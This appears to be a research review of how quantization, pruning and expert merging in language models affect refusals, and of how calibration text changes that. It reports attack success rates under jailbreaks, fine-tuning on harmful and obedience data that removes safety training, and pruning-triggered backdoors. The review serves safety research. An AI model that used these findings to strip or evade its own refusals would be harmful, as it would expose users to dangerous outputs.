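In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while a standard measure of answer quality fell by less than 2 points or improved. Someone who checked only quality would probably have approved those models. The refusal direction's cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in all of them, so refusals can fall even when the direction hardly moves.

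The difference between the 4-bit formats is the most interesting result for calibration text. AWQ and GPTQ always use calibration text, while GGUF files don't require it. A similar contrast appears across studies. Kadadekar reports that Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, but in the edge-deployment study the same model gained more refusals than it lost under NF4, which doesn't require calibration text either. Poorly matched calibration text could produce a gap like this.

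Other differences could also explain this. The paper combines earlier GGUF evaluations with newer AWQ and GPTQ evaluations that run on different software. A missing or altered chat template can reduce refusals sharply, as it did for Llama-2. Oddly, the quality score of Llama-3.2-1B also rose by more than 8 points after quantization, which suggests that something besides rounding had changed. A small experiment could show whether the calibration text matters by quantizing this model with GPTQ several times, using different texts, and testing every version with the same software and prompts.

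Kadadekar also found that, in the AWQ and GPTQ models, the 5% of neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest. The main hypothesis predicts this if general text fails to protect the parts of a model that respond to harmful requests. However, the extra error appeared across these models, so it can't be used to tell which ones lost their refusals. We also don't know whether calibrating with safety examples would have reduced it.

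Results in other languages also hint that the choice of calibration text matters. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tests harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. In three models quantized with GPTQ, the safety score for English changed by between −4.6 and +0.5 points, while the scores for Korean and Arabic fell by between 1.4 and 16.5 points. In one of these models, GPTQ lowered the Korean and Arabic scores by 6.8 and 9.1 points, but AWQ lowered them by only 1.1 and 3.8. If the calibration text was mostly English, as the usual defaults are, this fits the earlier finding that GPTQ degrades more than AWQ when calibration and test texts differ. But refusals in Korean and Arabic may be more fragile whatever the calibration text, so settling the question would require varying its language.

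### Why the text may matter more at 3 bits than at 8

A quantizer with b bits has 2ᵇ permitted values, which divide the range of the weights into 2ᵇ − 1 steps. There are 255 steps at 8 bits, 15 at 4 bits, 7 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. If the range stays the same, the typical rounding error compared with 8 bits is 17 times as large at 4 bits, about 36 times as large at 3 bits and 85 times as large at 2 bits.

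Calibration text affects where quantization error falls but doesn't remove it. At 8 bits there is very little error to redistribute, so even a badly chosen text should do little harm.

The condition from Yang and colleagues connects this to refusals. In a constructed example, a model prefers refusing to complying by a gap of 1, so its refusal is certain to survive if quantization changes both scores by less than 0.5. Suppose the largest change is 0.02 at 8 bits with general text, and that safety examples halve it. If changes in the scores grow in proportion to the rounding error, the results are:

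| Bits | Largest change, general text | Largest change, with safety examples | Refusal certain to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | With either text |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.17 | With either text |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | Only with safety examples |
| 2 | 1.70 | 0.85 | With neither text |

For this request, the choice of calibration text determines whether the model refuses at 3 bits. For a refusal with a gap of only 0.5, the limit is 0.25 and the choice determines the outcome at 4 bits. At 8 bits, it could matter only for requests on which the model was almost evenly split. The text's composition might therefore matter most at intermediate precision and less at 2 bits, where the errors could be too large whatever text is used. Real errors pass through many layers and won't grow this regularly, but the general pattern seems plausible.

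Refusals become less reliable as precision falls. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, AWQ versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat had attack success rates of 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 bits, 29.5% at 3 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. The GGUF results show a similar decline below 4 bits. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), human raters found that QUIK, a 4-bit method, reduced the safety of Llama models by less than 0.5%, while QuIP#, a 2-bit method, did worse. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a broader benchmark, as finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

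These results concern precision, not calibration text. Testing the prediction would require varying both, for example by using GPTQ at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits with general text, harmless chat and refusals as separate calibration sets. The 3-bit models would probably be the most informative, since 2-bit models may write so much nonsense that their refusal counts mean little.

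## What happens when the data used during quantization contain harmful examples?

The quantization experiments described so far used ordinary text or no text at all. Chen and colleagues also quantized models with harmful examples, and every resulting model answered at least half of the harmful requests in their test. But their methods train the model on the quantization data, and the same training makes a model comply even without quantization. Their result is therefore mainly about fine-tuning, and it doesn't apply to GPTQ or Wanda, which only collect statistics from a text.

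### Three kinds of data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained unquantized chat models on three kinds of data. Chen and colleagues borrowed this design and used similar data to quantize Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Their benign dataset consists of ordinary conversations from UltraChat. The harmful dataset has ten requests from AdvBench, each with an answer that complies. The obedience dataset has ten examples that contain nothing openly harmful but encourage the model to do whatever the user asks.

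The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, in percent, for models quantized to 4 bits. The original models had rates of 0.3% (Llama-2) and 9.2% (Gemma).

| Method | Llama-2, benign | Llama-2, obedience | Llama-2, harmful | Gemma, benign | Gemma, obedience | Gemma, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
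| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

Quantizing Llama-2 with harmful data gave rates 43 to 59 percentage points higher than quantizing it with benign data. The rates at 8 bits were only a little lower.

Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables. For Llama-2, the figure for AQLM with obedience data is 73.5% in the text but 75.5% in the tables, and the figure for LLM-QAT with harmful data is 83.7% in the text but 71.2% in the tables. For Gemma, the figure for AQLM with harmful data is 67.3% in the text but 55.4% in the tables. The tables are probably right, because their values appear again in the appendix.

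Chen and colleagues conclude that obedience data do more damage than openly harmful data. Their results support this for Gemma with all three methods, but for Llama-2 only with LLM-QAT, where it depends on one of the disputed figures. The comparison also isn't strict, because the models went through the obedience data ten times and the harmful data five times. They also tested the obedience models with a system prompt that demanded absolute obedience, while the other models got a milder one. The prompt alone can't explain the high rates, since the original Llama-2 stayed completely safe with a similar prompt in tests by Qi and colleagues. But it may still bring out behaviour that the model learned with that prompt.

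Other researchers can't check this because Chen and colleagues didn't release the obedience dataset. They also describe it inconsistently, in one place as free of explicit toxicity and in another as including ten AdvBench examples. The size of the benign dataset is unclear too, so it is hard to tell how much training produced the benign figures. They describe it as ten conversations in one passage, but a related experiment uses UltraChat_200k, which is far larger.

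### How much quantization adds

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for five passes on ten harmful examples, which took only five updates to the weights. The model then gave fully harmful answers to 50.0% of their test requests, up from 0.3%. Chen and colleagues list the same figure as their unquantized baseline, along with results for larger sets of harmful examples. In this table of ASRs, the number in parentheses is the difference from the 16-bit model trained on as many examples:

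| Version | Llama-2, 10 examples | Llama-2, 50 | Llama-2, 100 | Gemma, 10 examples | Gemma, 50 | Gemma, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 50.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 42.3 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| AQLM, 4-bit | 77.4 (+27.4) | 80.5 (+0.5) | 81.9 (+1.6) | 55.4 (+13.1) | 65.7 (−3.2) | 66.0 (−4.0) |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 71.2 (+21.2) | 92.6 (+12.6) | 93.8 (+13.5) | 52.9 (+10.6) | 74.2 (+5.3) | 75.9 (+5.9) |
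| QLoRA, 4-bit | 85.3 (+35.3) | 94.2 (+14.2) | 95.7 (+15.4) | 61.3 (+19.0) | 70.7 (+1.8) | 70.9 (+0.9) |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for more than half of the rise in every case. With a hundred examples, AQLM adds almost nothing to the rise for Llama-2, and the AQLM version of Gemma is slightly safer than the unquantized one. The pattern is similar with the obedience data. After ten passes, the unquantized Llama-2 reached 68.2%, and the quantized versions were 7 to 15 points higher.

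Rounding probably isn't the main cause of the large gaps at ten examples. A gap caused by rounding should almost disappear at 8 bits, but Llama-2's 8-bit gap is still 25.3 points with AQLM, 15.4 with LLM-QAT and 33.2 with QLoRA.

The baseline may explain more of it. All six figures for the unquantized Llama-2 after training on harmful or obedience data match those of Qi and colleagues, except that the values for 50 and 100 harmful examples are swapped. Chen and colleagues probably took them from that paper. If so, the subtraction compares results from different tests. Qi and colleagues tested on 330 requests of their own and counted only answers that GPT-4 gave the worst of five grades. They took their harmful training examples from a different collection than their test requests. Chen and colleagues drew both from AdvBench, so their quantized models had been trained on requests much like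 those in the test. If the test also included the training requests, a set of 100 would make up 19% of it.

Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, ran a cleaner comparison by training a small set of added weights, as QLoRA does, on top of the full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat and, separately, a GPTQ version. Both models trained on the same kind of mixture, 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues and 1,000 ordinary ones. The full-precision model ended with an ASR of 89.4% and the quantized one with 83.7%, so quantization did not raise the ASR in this comparison. With only one result for each model, the small difference may not be meaningful.

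*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* concludes the opposite, that quantized models lose their safety training much more easily during fine-tuning. It argues that rounding errors first shift the model away from safe behaviour and then distort the path that training takes. Both findings could be right, because a hundred harmful examples undo the safety training of almost any of these models, which leaves little room for quantization to make things worse. The difference might be easier to see with fewer or milder examples.

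Chen and colleagues give no results for unquantized models trained on benign data, but Qi and colleagues do, for other datasets. They found that one pass of training on ordinary instruction data raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from below 1% to between 12.1% and 18.8%. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) later reported a similar rise in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on maths, film reviews or code, and a larger one when the data also contained harmful samples. The benign results for AQLM (18.5%) and LLM-QAT (16.9%) fall within Qi and colleagues' range, so fine-tuning alone could explain them. QLoRA's 42.3% is much higher. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of weights that QLoRA trains, which is possible. Rounding is a less likely cause, since the rate was already 41.7% at 8 bits.

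Precision seems to matter below 4 bits. With UltraChat as the data, going from 8 bits to 4 raised the ASR by less than 2 percentage points for each of the three methods. At 2 bits, the ASR reached 40.1% with AQLM, 36.9% with LLM-QAT and 82.0% with QLoRA. Coarse rounding can evidently make a model much less safe even when the data contain nothing harmful.

### Harmful text as statistics and as a training signal

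Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the recorded answers more likely. Qi and colleagues write the quantity it minimises as

−Σ log p(answer | prompt)

where the sum runs over the training examples. If the answers are harmful, this loss is lowest for a model that gives them.

GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda are designed to keep each layer's output unchanged. If they did this perfectly, the compressed model would refuse exactly as often as the original, even if every calibration text were harmful. This objective doesn't reward harmful answers, but Wee and colleagues consider it incomplete for quantization because it doesn't reward refusals either.

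AQLM can use a text in both ways. It represents each group of weights as a sum of entries from learned tables, and *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (2024) chooses those entries with the same aim. Harmful text supplies only statistics in that step, so the fine-tuning that follows is a much more plausible cause of AQLM's 77.4%.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the recorded answers either. *LLM-QAT* (2023), the paper that introduced the method of that name, trains the quantized model on text that the original model generated, with the original model's predictions as labels. To see what difference the labels make, suppose the original model complies with a particular harmful request 1% of the time and refuses otherwise. If we treat the start of its reply as a single choice between the two, the losses are:

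| Quantized model's chance of complying | Loss with the harmful answer as label | Loss with the original's predictions as labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.56 |

Both columns use the same request. Training on the harmful answer pushes the model towards complying, while training on the original model's predictions keeps compliance at 1%. The high rates that Chen and colleagues report for LLM-QAT suggest they used the recorded answers as labels, which departs from the original LLM-QAT method.

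Chen and colleagues call all of these texts calibration datasets and warn engineers to check them for harmful samples. This is sensible advice for methods that train on the answers. With GPTQ, AWQ or Wanda, harmful text could still make a compressed model less safe than better text would, but the 70 to 95% rates above don't measure the size of that effect.

### Harmful requests paired with refusals

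Harmful requests can be useful calibration data because they activate the parts of a model that recognise them. Language models process text from left to right, so the original model's activations on a request don't depend on the answer that follows. Chhabra and Khalili found the original models' refusal direction near the end of the request, and the statistics collected there are the same whether the answer is harmful or a refusal.

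The activation statistics collected during calibration depend on whether the examples contain refusals or harmful answers, because they reflect which channels are active while the model declines or helps. Harmful answers also tend to be much longer than refusals, so they would dominate the averages. Wanda might then keep some of the weights that Orgad and colleagues linked to harmful answers, preserving more of the model's ability to comply. Nobody seems to have tested this by calibrating Wanda or GPTQ on harmful answers and counting refusals.

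Refusals are also useful if the compression software turns out to train on the calibration text, because they teach the model to refuse. Qi and colleagues tried adding them to the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model. Training on 100 harmful examples had raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8%. With 100 safety examples mixed in, the rate was 23.0%, a large improvement but still far above where the model started. The drawback is likely to be over-refusal. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, a pruned model went back to refusing benign prompts after it was retrained on data with safety examples.

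There is much less evidence that refusals help when a method uses them only as statistics, and most of it comes from Chhabra and Khalili's experiment with Wanda. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) adds a test on models that an attacker had altered so that pruning would make them unsafe. Calibrating on 512 harmful requests paired with refusals, instead of WikiText, clearly lowered the attack success rate under SparseGPT but helped less under Wanda, and it didn't reliably stop the attack. The stronger effect under SparseGPT is consistent with its greater sensitivity to calibration text, though ordinary models may respond differently.

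## Can expert pruning or merging remove safety behaviour, and does calibration prevent it?

Deleting or merging experts can probably make a model refuse less, but few researchers have counted refusals after either. The closest good evidence comes from *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026), which ran fewer experts for each token without deleting any. Under a jailbreak, three of its nine models then answered clearly more of the harmful requests. No known experiment adds safety examples to the calibration set of a pruning or merging method and then counts refusals. The case for adding them rests on how these methods rank experts and on experiments with other abilities, such as coding.

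### Routers and experts

Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and in every layer a router picks eight of them for each token. A layer's output is

y(x) = Σ gⱼ(x) fⱼ(x)

where x stands for the token's activations, fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and gⱼ(x) is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for the experts it didn't pick. Each token passes through 48 × 8 = 384 experts in total, so no single expert handles harmful requests alone, though some may be far more active on them than others.

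When an engineer deletes an expert, the router picks the next-best one and, in many models, rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1. The damage depends on how well the remaining experts can make up for the missing one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, use a small example to show that the size of an expert's output isn't enough to judge this. Suppose three equally weighted experts output 8, 3 and 10, which average 7. Deleting the third without a replacement lowers the average to 5.5, a change of 1.5. If the third expert had output −10 instead, the average would have been 0.33, and deleting it would have changed the result by about 5.2. Deleting the third expert does more damage in the second case because its output opposes the others, even though its size is the same. If some experts favour refusing a request while the rest favour answering, a ranking by size could therefore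 underrate the ones that favour refusing. This is speculation, since Song and Zheng's argument is about outputs in general.

### Ranking experts by use and by output

The simplest ranking counts how often the router picks each expert while the model reads the calibration text, and deletes the least used. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a different score:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that expert j receives

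REAP scores each expert by the router weight times the size of the expert's output, averaged over only the tokens routed to that expert. A rarely used expert can therefore score highly if it contributes a lot when the router does pick it. Lasby and colleagues chose this average because pruning by an average over all tokens tends to delete specialists. When they deleted half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, its average coding score fell from 0.636 to 0.010 with the frequency ranking and to 0.619 with REAP.

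A constructed example shows how each ranking responds to safety text. A specialist receives 1% of the tokens in general text and 30% of those in safety examples. Its weighted output averages 0.2 on general text and 1.0 on safety text. A generalist receives 10% of the tokens in either kind of text, with a weighted output of 0.5. One of the two has to go:

| Share of safety tokens | Specialist's share of tokens | Frequency ranking deletes | Specialist's REAP score | REAP deletes |
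|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Specialist | 0.20 | Specialist |
| 1% | 1.3% | Specialist | 0.39 | Specialist |
| 5% | 2.5% | Specialist | 0.69 | Generalist |
| 20% | 6.8% | Specialist | 0.91 | Generalist |
| 40% | 12.6% | Generalist | 0.96 | Generalist |

Ranking experts by frequency keeps the specialist only when safety examples make up at least about 31% of the calibration tokens, while REAP keeps it at about 2%. The router sends few general-text tokens to the specialist, so even a few safety examples supply most of the tokens that REAP averages to score it.

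Adding safety examples can also have no effect on which experts REAP removes. If the specialist's weighted output were 0.4 on both general and safety text, its score would stay at 0.4 whatever the mixture, and REAP would always delete it. At 0.6, REAP would always keep it, even with no safety examples, as long as general text reached it at least once. An expert that receives no tokens has no average, so a handful of examples could determine whether REAP keeps it.

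### How merging differs from deletion

Merging replaces a group of experts with one new expert that blends their weights. In older methods, the new expert also takes on the group's combined router weight. Lasby and colleagues argue that this costs the router some of its control. Before merging, it can shift the balance between two experts from token to token, but afterwards the balance is fixed. Let r be the share of the pair's router weight that goes to expert i on a given token, and α the fixed share of expert i in the blend. If we treat the outputs as blending in the same way as the weights, which is a simplification, the squared error on that token is

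(gᵢ + gⱼ)² × (r − α)² × ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²

The error disappears only if the router always balances the two experts in the same way, or if both compute the same thing.

Calibration text affects α because these methods weight each expert by how often the router uses it. If the specialist and the generalist from the example are merged using general text alone, the specialist accounts for one in 11 of the pair's uses, so α is about 9%. With 20% safety text, α rises to about 40%. If the router used to give the specialist 90% of the pair's weight on harmful requests, 40% is still much too low, though closer than 9%. Adding safety examples would thus change a merged expert gradually, whereas in pruning it changes nothing until one expert overtakes another in the ranking.

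REAM, a newer merging method, keeps the experts with the highest REAP scores and averages the others into them, without adding up the router weights. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared it with REAP on five tasks from Hostinger, a web-hosting company. Both methods keep almost the same experts, so the comparison isolates what happens to the rest. With a quarter of the experts gone, Qwen3-30B kept this much of its original score:

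| Kind of task | REAP (deletion) | REAM (merging) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying and extracting | 101.5% | 97.7% |
| Writing | 93.6% | 62.5% |

Merging experts may harm refusals more than deleting experts does, because a model has to write a reply to refuse a request. This is an inference from effects on general ability. Being short wouldn't necessarily protect refusals, because REAM lowered the pass rate for domain-name descriptions of about 20 tokens by 31.1 points.

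Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage. When Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, an older merging method beat REAP on multiple-choice questions (0.542 against 0.503) but scored only 0.008 on creative writing, where REAP scored 0.718.

Merging doesn't have to use calibration text. *SLEM* (Kim, Soro and colleagues, 2026) chooses and merges experts using only the experts' weights. When it cut the number of experts in LFM2-8B-A1B by a quarter, the compressed model averaged 56.7 on mathematics and coding. The best competing method that used calibration text averaged 43.6, and the original model averaged 67.6. A method like this avoids the risk of losing refusals because of badly chosen calibration text, but it also can't benefit from safety examples.

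### Which abilities survive

The calibration text can determine whether a pruned model still writes working code. Lasby and colleagues calibrated several methods on either C4 or a collection of coding exercises. With C4, coding scores collapsed, and some models scored zero because they no longer wrote coherent text. Multiple-choice scores, however, were slightly better with C4.

Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, ran a more controlled version with REAP. They removed 30% of the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, quantized every version to 4 bits, and changed only the calibration text. The official mixture in the table is the default set for REAP:

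| Calibration text | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Math-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU-R (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official mixture | 0.713 | 0.148 | 0.539 | 0.883 | 0.811 |
| C4 | 0.281 | 0.524 | 0.297 | 0.898 | 0.827 |
| Code only | 0.665 | 0.516 | 0.557 | 0.891 | 0.796 |
| Mathematics only | 0.720 | 0.264 | 0.560 | 0.896 | 0.804 |

The 4-bit model with all its experts scored 0.957 on HumanEval, so quantization doesn't explain the low scores. C4 gave the worst result on HumanEval but the best on MBPP, although both tests require short Python programs. A real loss of coding ability should lower both scores, so part of the difference may come from how the models format their answers. Benazir and colleagues also used a single random seed. The low Math-Hard score with C4 makes it more likely that the calibration text did change the model's abilities. Results on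 safety might also depend on the benchmark, with two refusal benchmarks leading to opposite conclusions.

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, found much smaller effects. They pruned gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, by searching for the subset of experts that best reproduces each layer's output on the calibration text. Pruned models scored 0.389 on MathQA after calibration on C4 and 0.408 after calibration on competition mathematics. On MMLU, calibration on C4 gave the higher score, 0.617 compared with 0.585 for mathematics. All four scores were higher than the unpruned model's. With 24 experts left in each layer, adding more calibration text didn't consistently help.

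These findings don't really conflict with the collapse on code, because Salim and colleagues tested knowledge and mathematics. C4 also did well on GSM8K and MMLU-R in Benazir and colleagues' experiment. Calibrating on C4 seems to be a good way to preserve abilities that resemble its text, but risky for others. C4 probably contains few refusals, so its effect on refusal may be closer to its effect on coding than on general knowledge, but that too is an inference.

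The language of the calibration text can also matter. In experiments by Salim and colleagues, English text worked about as well as text in the test language when most experts were kept, but worse under heavier pruning. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a study of their own in which English calibration weakened a pruned model's Lithuanian. Calibrating only on English refusals may therefore not protect refusals in other languages.

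### Prompts and answers in the calibration set

Rasymas and Kvedaras calibrated on 5,666 whole conversations from Hostinger's products. These conversations closely matched the tasks, but answers made up only 8.7% of the calibration tokens because the prompts were long. The worst losses were in generated text. Between 89.8% and 95.2% of each significant loss on email templates came from answers that broke a hard requirement, such as producing valid JSON, having a working mobile layout or ending when they should.

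The experiments all used the same 8.7% share of answer text, so they can't show whether that share caused the harm. REAP at 25% used the same conversations and didn't significantly harm Qwen3-30B's email templates, so a small share of answer text doesn't always cause harm. The paper cites a separate study that found a benefit from adding the model's own generated text to the calibration data when tasks involve long answers.

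A calibration set made up mostly of prompts may harm refusals less than long answers. *SafeStart*, described next, traces nearly all lost refusals to the prompt and the first generated token. If the same holds when experts are deleted, the most useful calibration tokens would be the harmful request and the opening of the refusal, and the rest of a long refusal would add little.

### Refusals with fewer experts running

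Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues studied a way to speed up models by keeping all the experts in memory but running only about two thirds of the usual number for each token. The router still ranks the experts, but the software skips the lowest-ranked of those that would normally run. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, ran three experts per layer instead of four. The method uses no calibration text.

Each model received 472 harmful requests, wrapped in a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, and a classifier judged the answers. The attack success rate rose by 18.4 points for Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points for OLMoE and 6.6 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points. Two people who labelled answers without knowing which version had written them measured a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, so the classifier overstated it somewhat. Repeated runs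 of the original models with the prompts in a different order changed the rate by at most 2.75 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Six of the nine models did not show this effect. Two of them, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B, became safer, and the other four showed no significant rise. The three affected models don't rescale their router weights, so dropping an expert also weakens the combined output of the remaining experts. Four of the unaffected models do rescale them, but the other two don't, so the lack of rescaling can't fully explain the effect.

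Most of the harm arises while the model processes the prompt and generates the first token. When all the experts ran during that stage, at most 0.9 points of the rise remained. The paper's repair runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, then returns to the smaller number. A pruned model can't use this repair because its deleted experts are no longer available.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to deleting experts. Dropping the lowest-ranked expert for each token removes a small contribution from every token, while deletion removes some experts completely and barely affects tokens that never used them. Deletion also lets the router choose another expert in place of the deleted one. The experiment does show that losing expert computation is enough to make a mixture-of-experts model refuse less often, with almost no loss of accuracy and without any calibration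 text being used.

### Safety scores after experts have gone

Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026), in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, did delete and merge experts, and reported a combined score for safety, bias and ethics. Their own method, MAESTRO, tracks how tokens move from expert to expert through the layers while the model writes, and deletes the experts with the fewest visits in the long run. After compression they trained each model briefly on 2,000 ordinary conversations. These are some of the scores for GPT-OSS-20B:

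| Version | Safety, bias and ethics | Science and medicine | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.17 | 56.82 | 74.16 |
| MAESTRO, 25% removed | 57.97 | 57.30 | 73.92 |
| MAESTRO, 25% removed, no further training | 57.28 | 55.56 | 47.85 |
| MAESTRO, 50% removed | 56.14 | 50.61 | 71.84 |
| REAP, 50% removed | 56.62 | 44.70 | 71.17 |
| Merging, 50% removed | 56.24 | 39.26 | 69.17 |
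| Random deletion, 50% removed | 57.82 | 44.78 | 65.21 |

The safety score never fell by more than 3.3 points with any method on either model tested, but this is weak evidence that safety survived, because the score barely changes even when a model is heavily damaged. Deleting half the experts at random lowered it by only 0.35 points, and the version whose language understanding fell by 26 points lost less than one point on safety.

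None of its three parts measures refusal either. Winogender tests for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Moral Stories tests judgements about everyday conduct. Goel and colleagues call these tests an imperfect proxy and recommend targeted safety evaluations before anyone deploys a compressed model. Their training step would also complicate a refusal test, because Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary conversations can weaken refusals even without pruning.

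The most direct study appears to be a 2026 workshop paper by Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues, *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression with Mixture-of-Expert Models*. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite it as finding that permanently compressing mixture-of-experts models degrades safety. This supports the suspicion that pruning and merging experts do harm, but from a one-line citation we can't tell how much, or whether the calibration text made a difference.

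Song and Zheng provide indirect evidence. They calibrated RAZOR on 2,048 examples that included mathematics, code, instructions and tool use. They deliberately left out safety text, which they used instead as one of eight domains for testing how far a pruned model's predictions drift from the original's. Averaged over the eight domains, RAZOR caused less drift than REAP in all four comparisons. But drift on a fixed text doesn't measure how often a model refuses, and the average could hide a loss in one domain.

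### Experts that refusal depends on

According to Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, studies from several research groups, including *SAFEx* (2025), show that refusal in mixture-of-experts models depends on a small number of experts and routers, and that a model without them keeps most of its accuracy. An engineer who deleted them would therefore not find out from accuracy tests alone.

The researchers chose those experts for their link to refusal, while compression methods select experts that are rarely used or produce small outputs. Wei and colleagues' work on individual weights differs from ordinary pruning in the same way. To learn whether these findings apply to compression, researchers would have to check how often REAP or a frequency ranking deletes the experts that refusal depends on, first with general calibration text and then with safety examples added.

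Even then, rankings might not pick out the right experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) suppressed refusals in three models by adding a vector to their activations. Adding it to single experts, at the place where it worked for the whole layer, recovered only 54% of the effect on average. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the model's parts rather than controlled by a single mechanism. They also found that the refusal signals inside the model differ from those in the router's choices.

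If the router sends harmful and harmless requests to mostly the same experts, adding safety examples to the calibration data will hardly change how often each expert is used, so pruning by frequency would delete the same experts as before. REAP's scores could still change, because they also measure the size of each expert's outputs, but neither method would detect a change only in an output's direction. RAZOR does take direction into account, so it would be worth testing with safety examples.

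Such a test should count refusals before any further training. It should also include a method that uses only the weights, such as SLEM for merging or Liu and colleagues' score for pruning, to show how many refusals disappear without calibration text.

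## How many safety examples are needed, and of what kind?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that raises the share of safety examples in steps and counts refusals at each step, whether for quantization, pruning or expert compression. Most experiments compare only the two extremes. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, compares calibration on refusals alone with calibration on Alpaca alone. The best clues come from stepwise experiments on other behaviour, and from two methods whose calibration sets contain only safety examples. With both methods, a few dozen examples did about as well as several hundred, or better.

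### Share and number

The share of safety examples in a calibration set determines how much they count in the averages that a method like Wanda computes. Using more examples in the same proportions makes those averages more accurate. For instance, doubling both the refusals and the web passages leaves the expected averages unchanged but reduces their random error by about 30%.

Calibration sets usually have a fixed size, so the share and the number rise together and an experiment can't tell which of them helped. A third set solves this. In the constructed sets below, all examples have the same length, because the share depends on tokens:

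| Set | Safety examples | General passages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 112 | 12.5% |
| B | 64 | 64 | 50% |
| C | 64 | 448 | 12.5% |

Suppose B protects refusals better than A. If C does as well as B, the number of examples explains the gain. If C does no better than A, the share explains it.

Yang and colleagues come closest to this design in their work on whether a quantized model still recognises unanswerable questions. They varied the share of doubtful questions in a GPTQ calibration set, and at a share of 50% they also varied the size of the set:

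| Total examples | Doubtful questions | Share | Same decision as original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 0% | 81.0% |
| 128 | 32 | 25% | 81.1% |
| 64 | 32 | 50% | 82.5% |
| 128 | 64 | 50% | 81.4% |
| 256 | 128 | 50% | 82.4% |
| 128 | 96 | 75% | 85.0% |
| 128 | 128 | 100% | 80.8% |

Quadrupling the size of the calibration set while keeping the share of safety examples constant changed agreement by about a point, in no consistent direction. A 25% share did about as well as none. The good result at 75% depends partly on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, which GPTQ damaged badly. The averages imply that this model kept about 24% of its decisions with the 75% mixture and 14% with the 64-example set. Excluding it reduces the 75% mixture's lead over the 64-example set from 2.5 points to 1.4.

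The choice of calibration text mattered much less with AWQ than with GPTQ. Across four calibration sets (Wikipedia text, random questions, and mixtures with 50% and 75% doubtful questions), agreement on the same test ranged from 84.0% to 85.6% with AWQ and from 74.5% to 85.0% with GPTQ. A curve for refusals would probably be flatter for AWQ too.

Yang and colleagues also explain why they expect no single best share. Suppose a share θ of the cases an engineer cares about are borderline ones, and a share r of the calibration set consists of such cases. If borderline and ordinary texts don't overlap, and the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, then

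|average loss in use − average loss on the calibration mixture| ≤ |θ − r|

The limit is tightest when r equals θ. An engineer who cares equally about refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones would therefore start with 50% safety examples, even if harmful requests are rare in practice. This is only a starting point, because with 10% safety examples the limit would be 0.4, which is too loose to predict much, and because GPTQ minimises errors in each layer's output rather than changes in the model's decisions.

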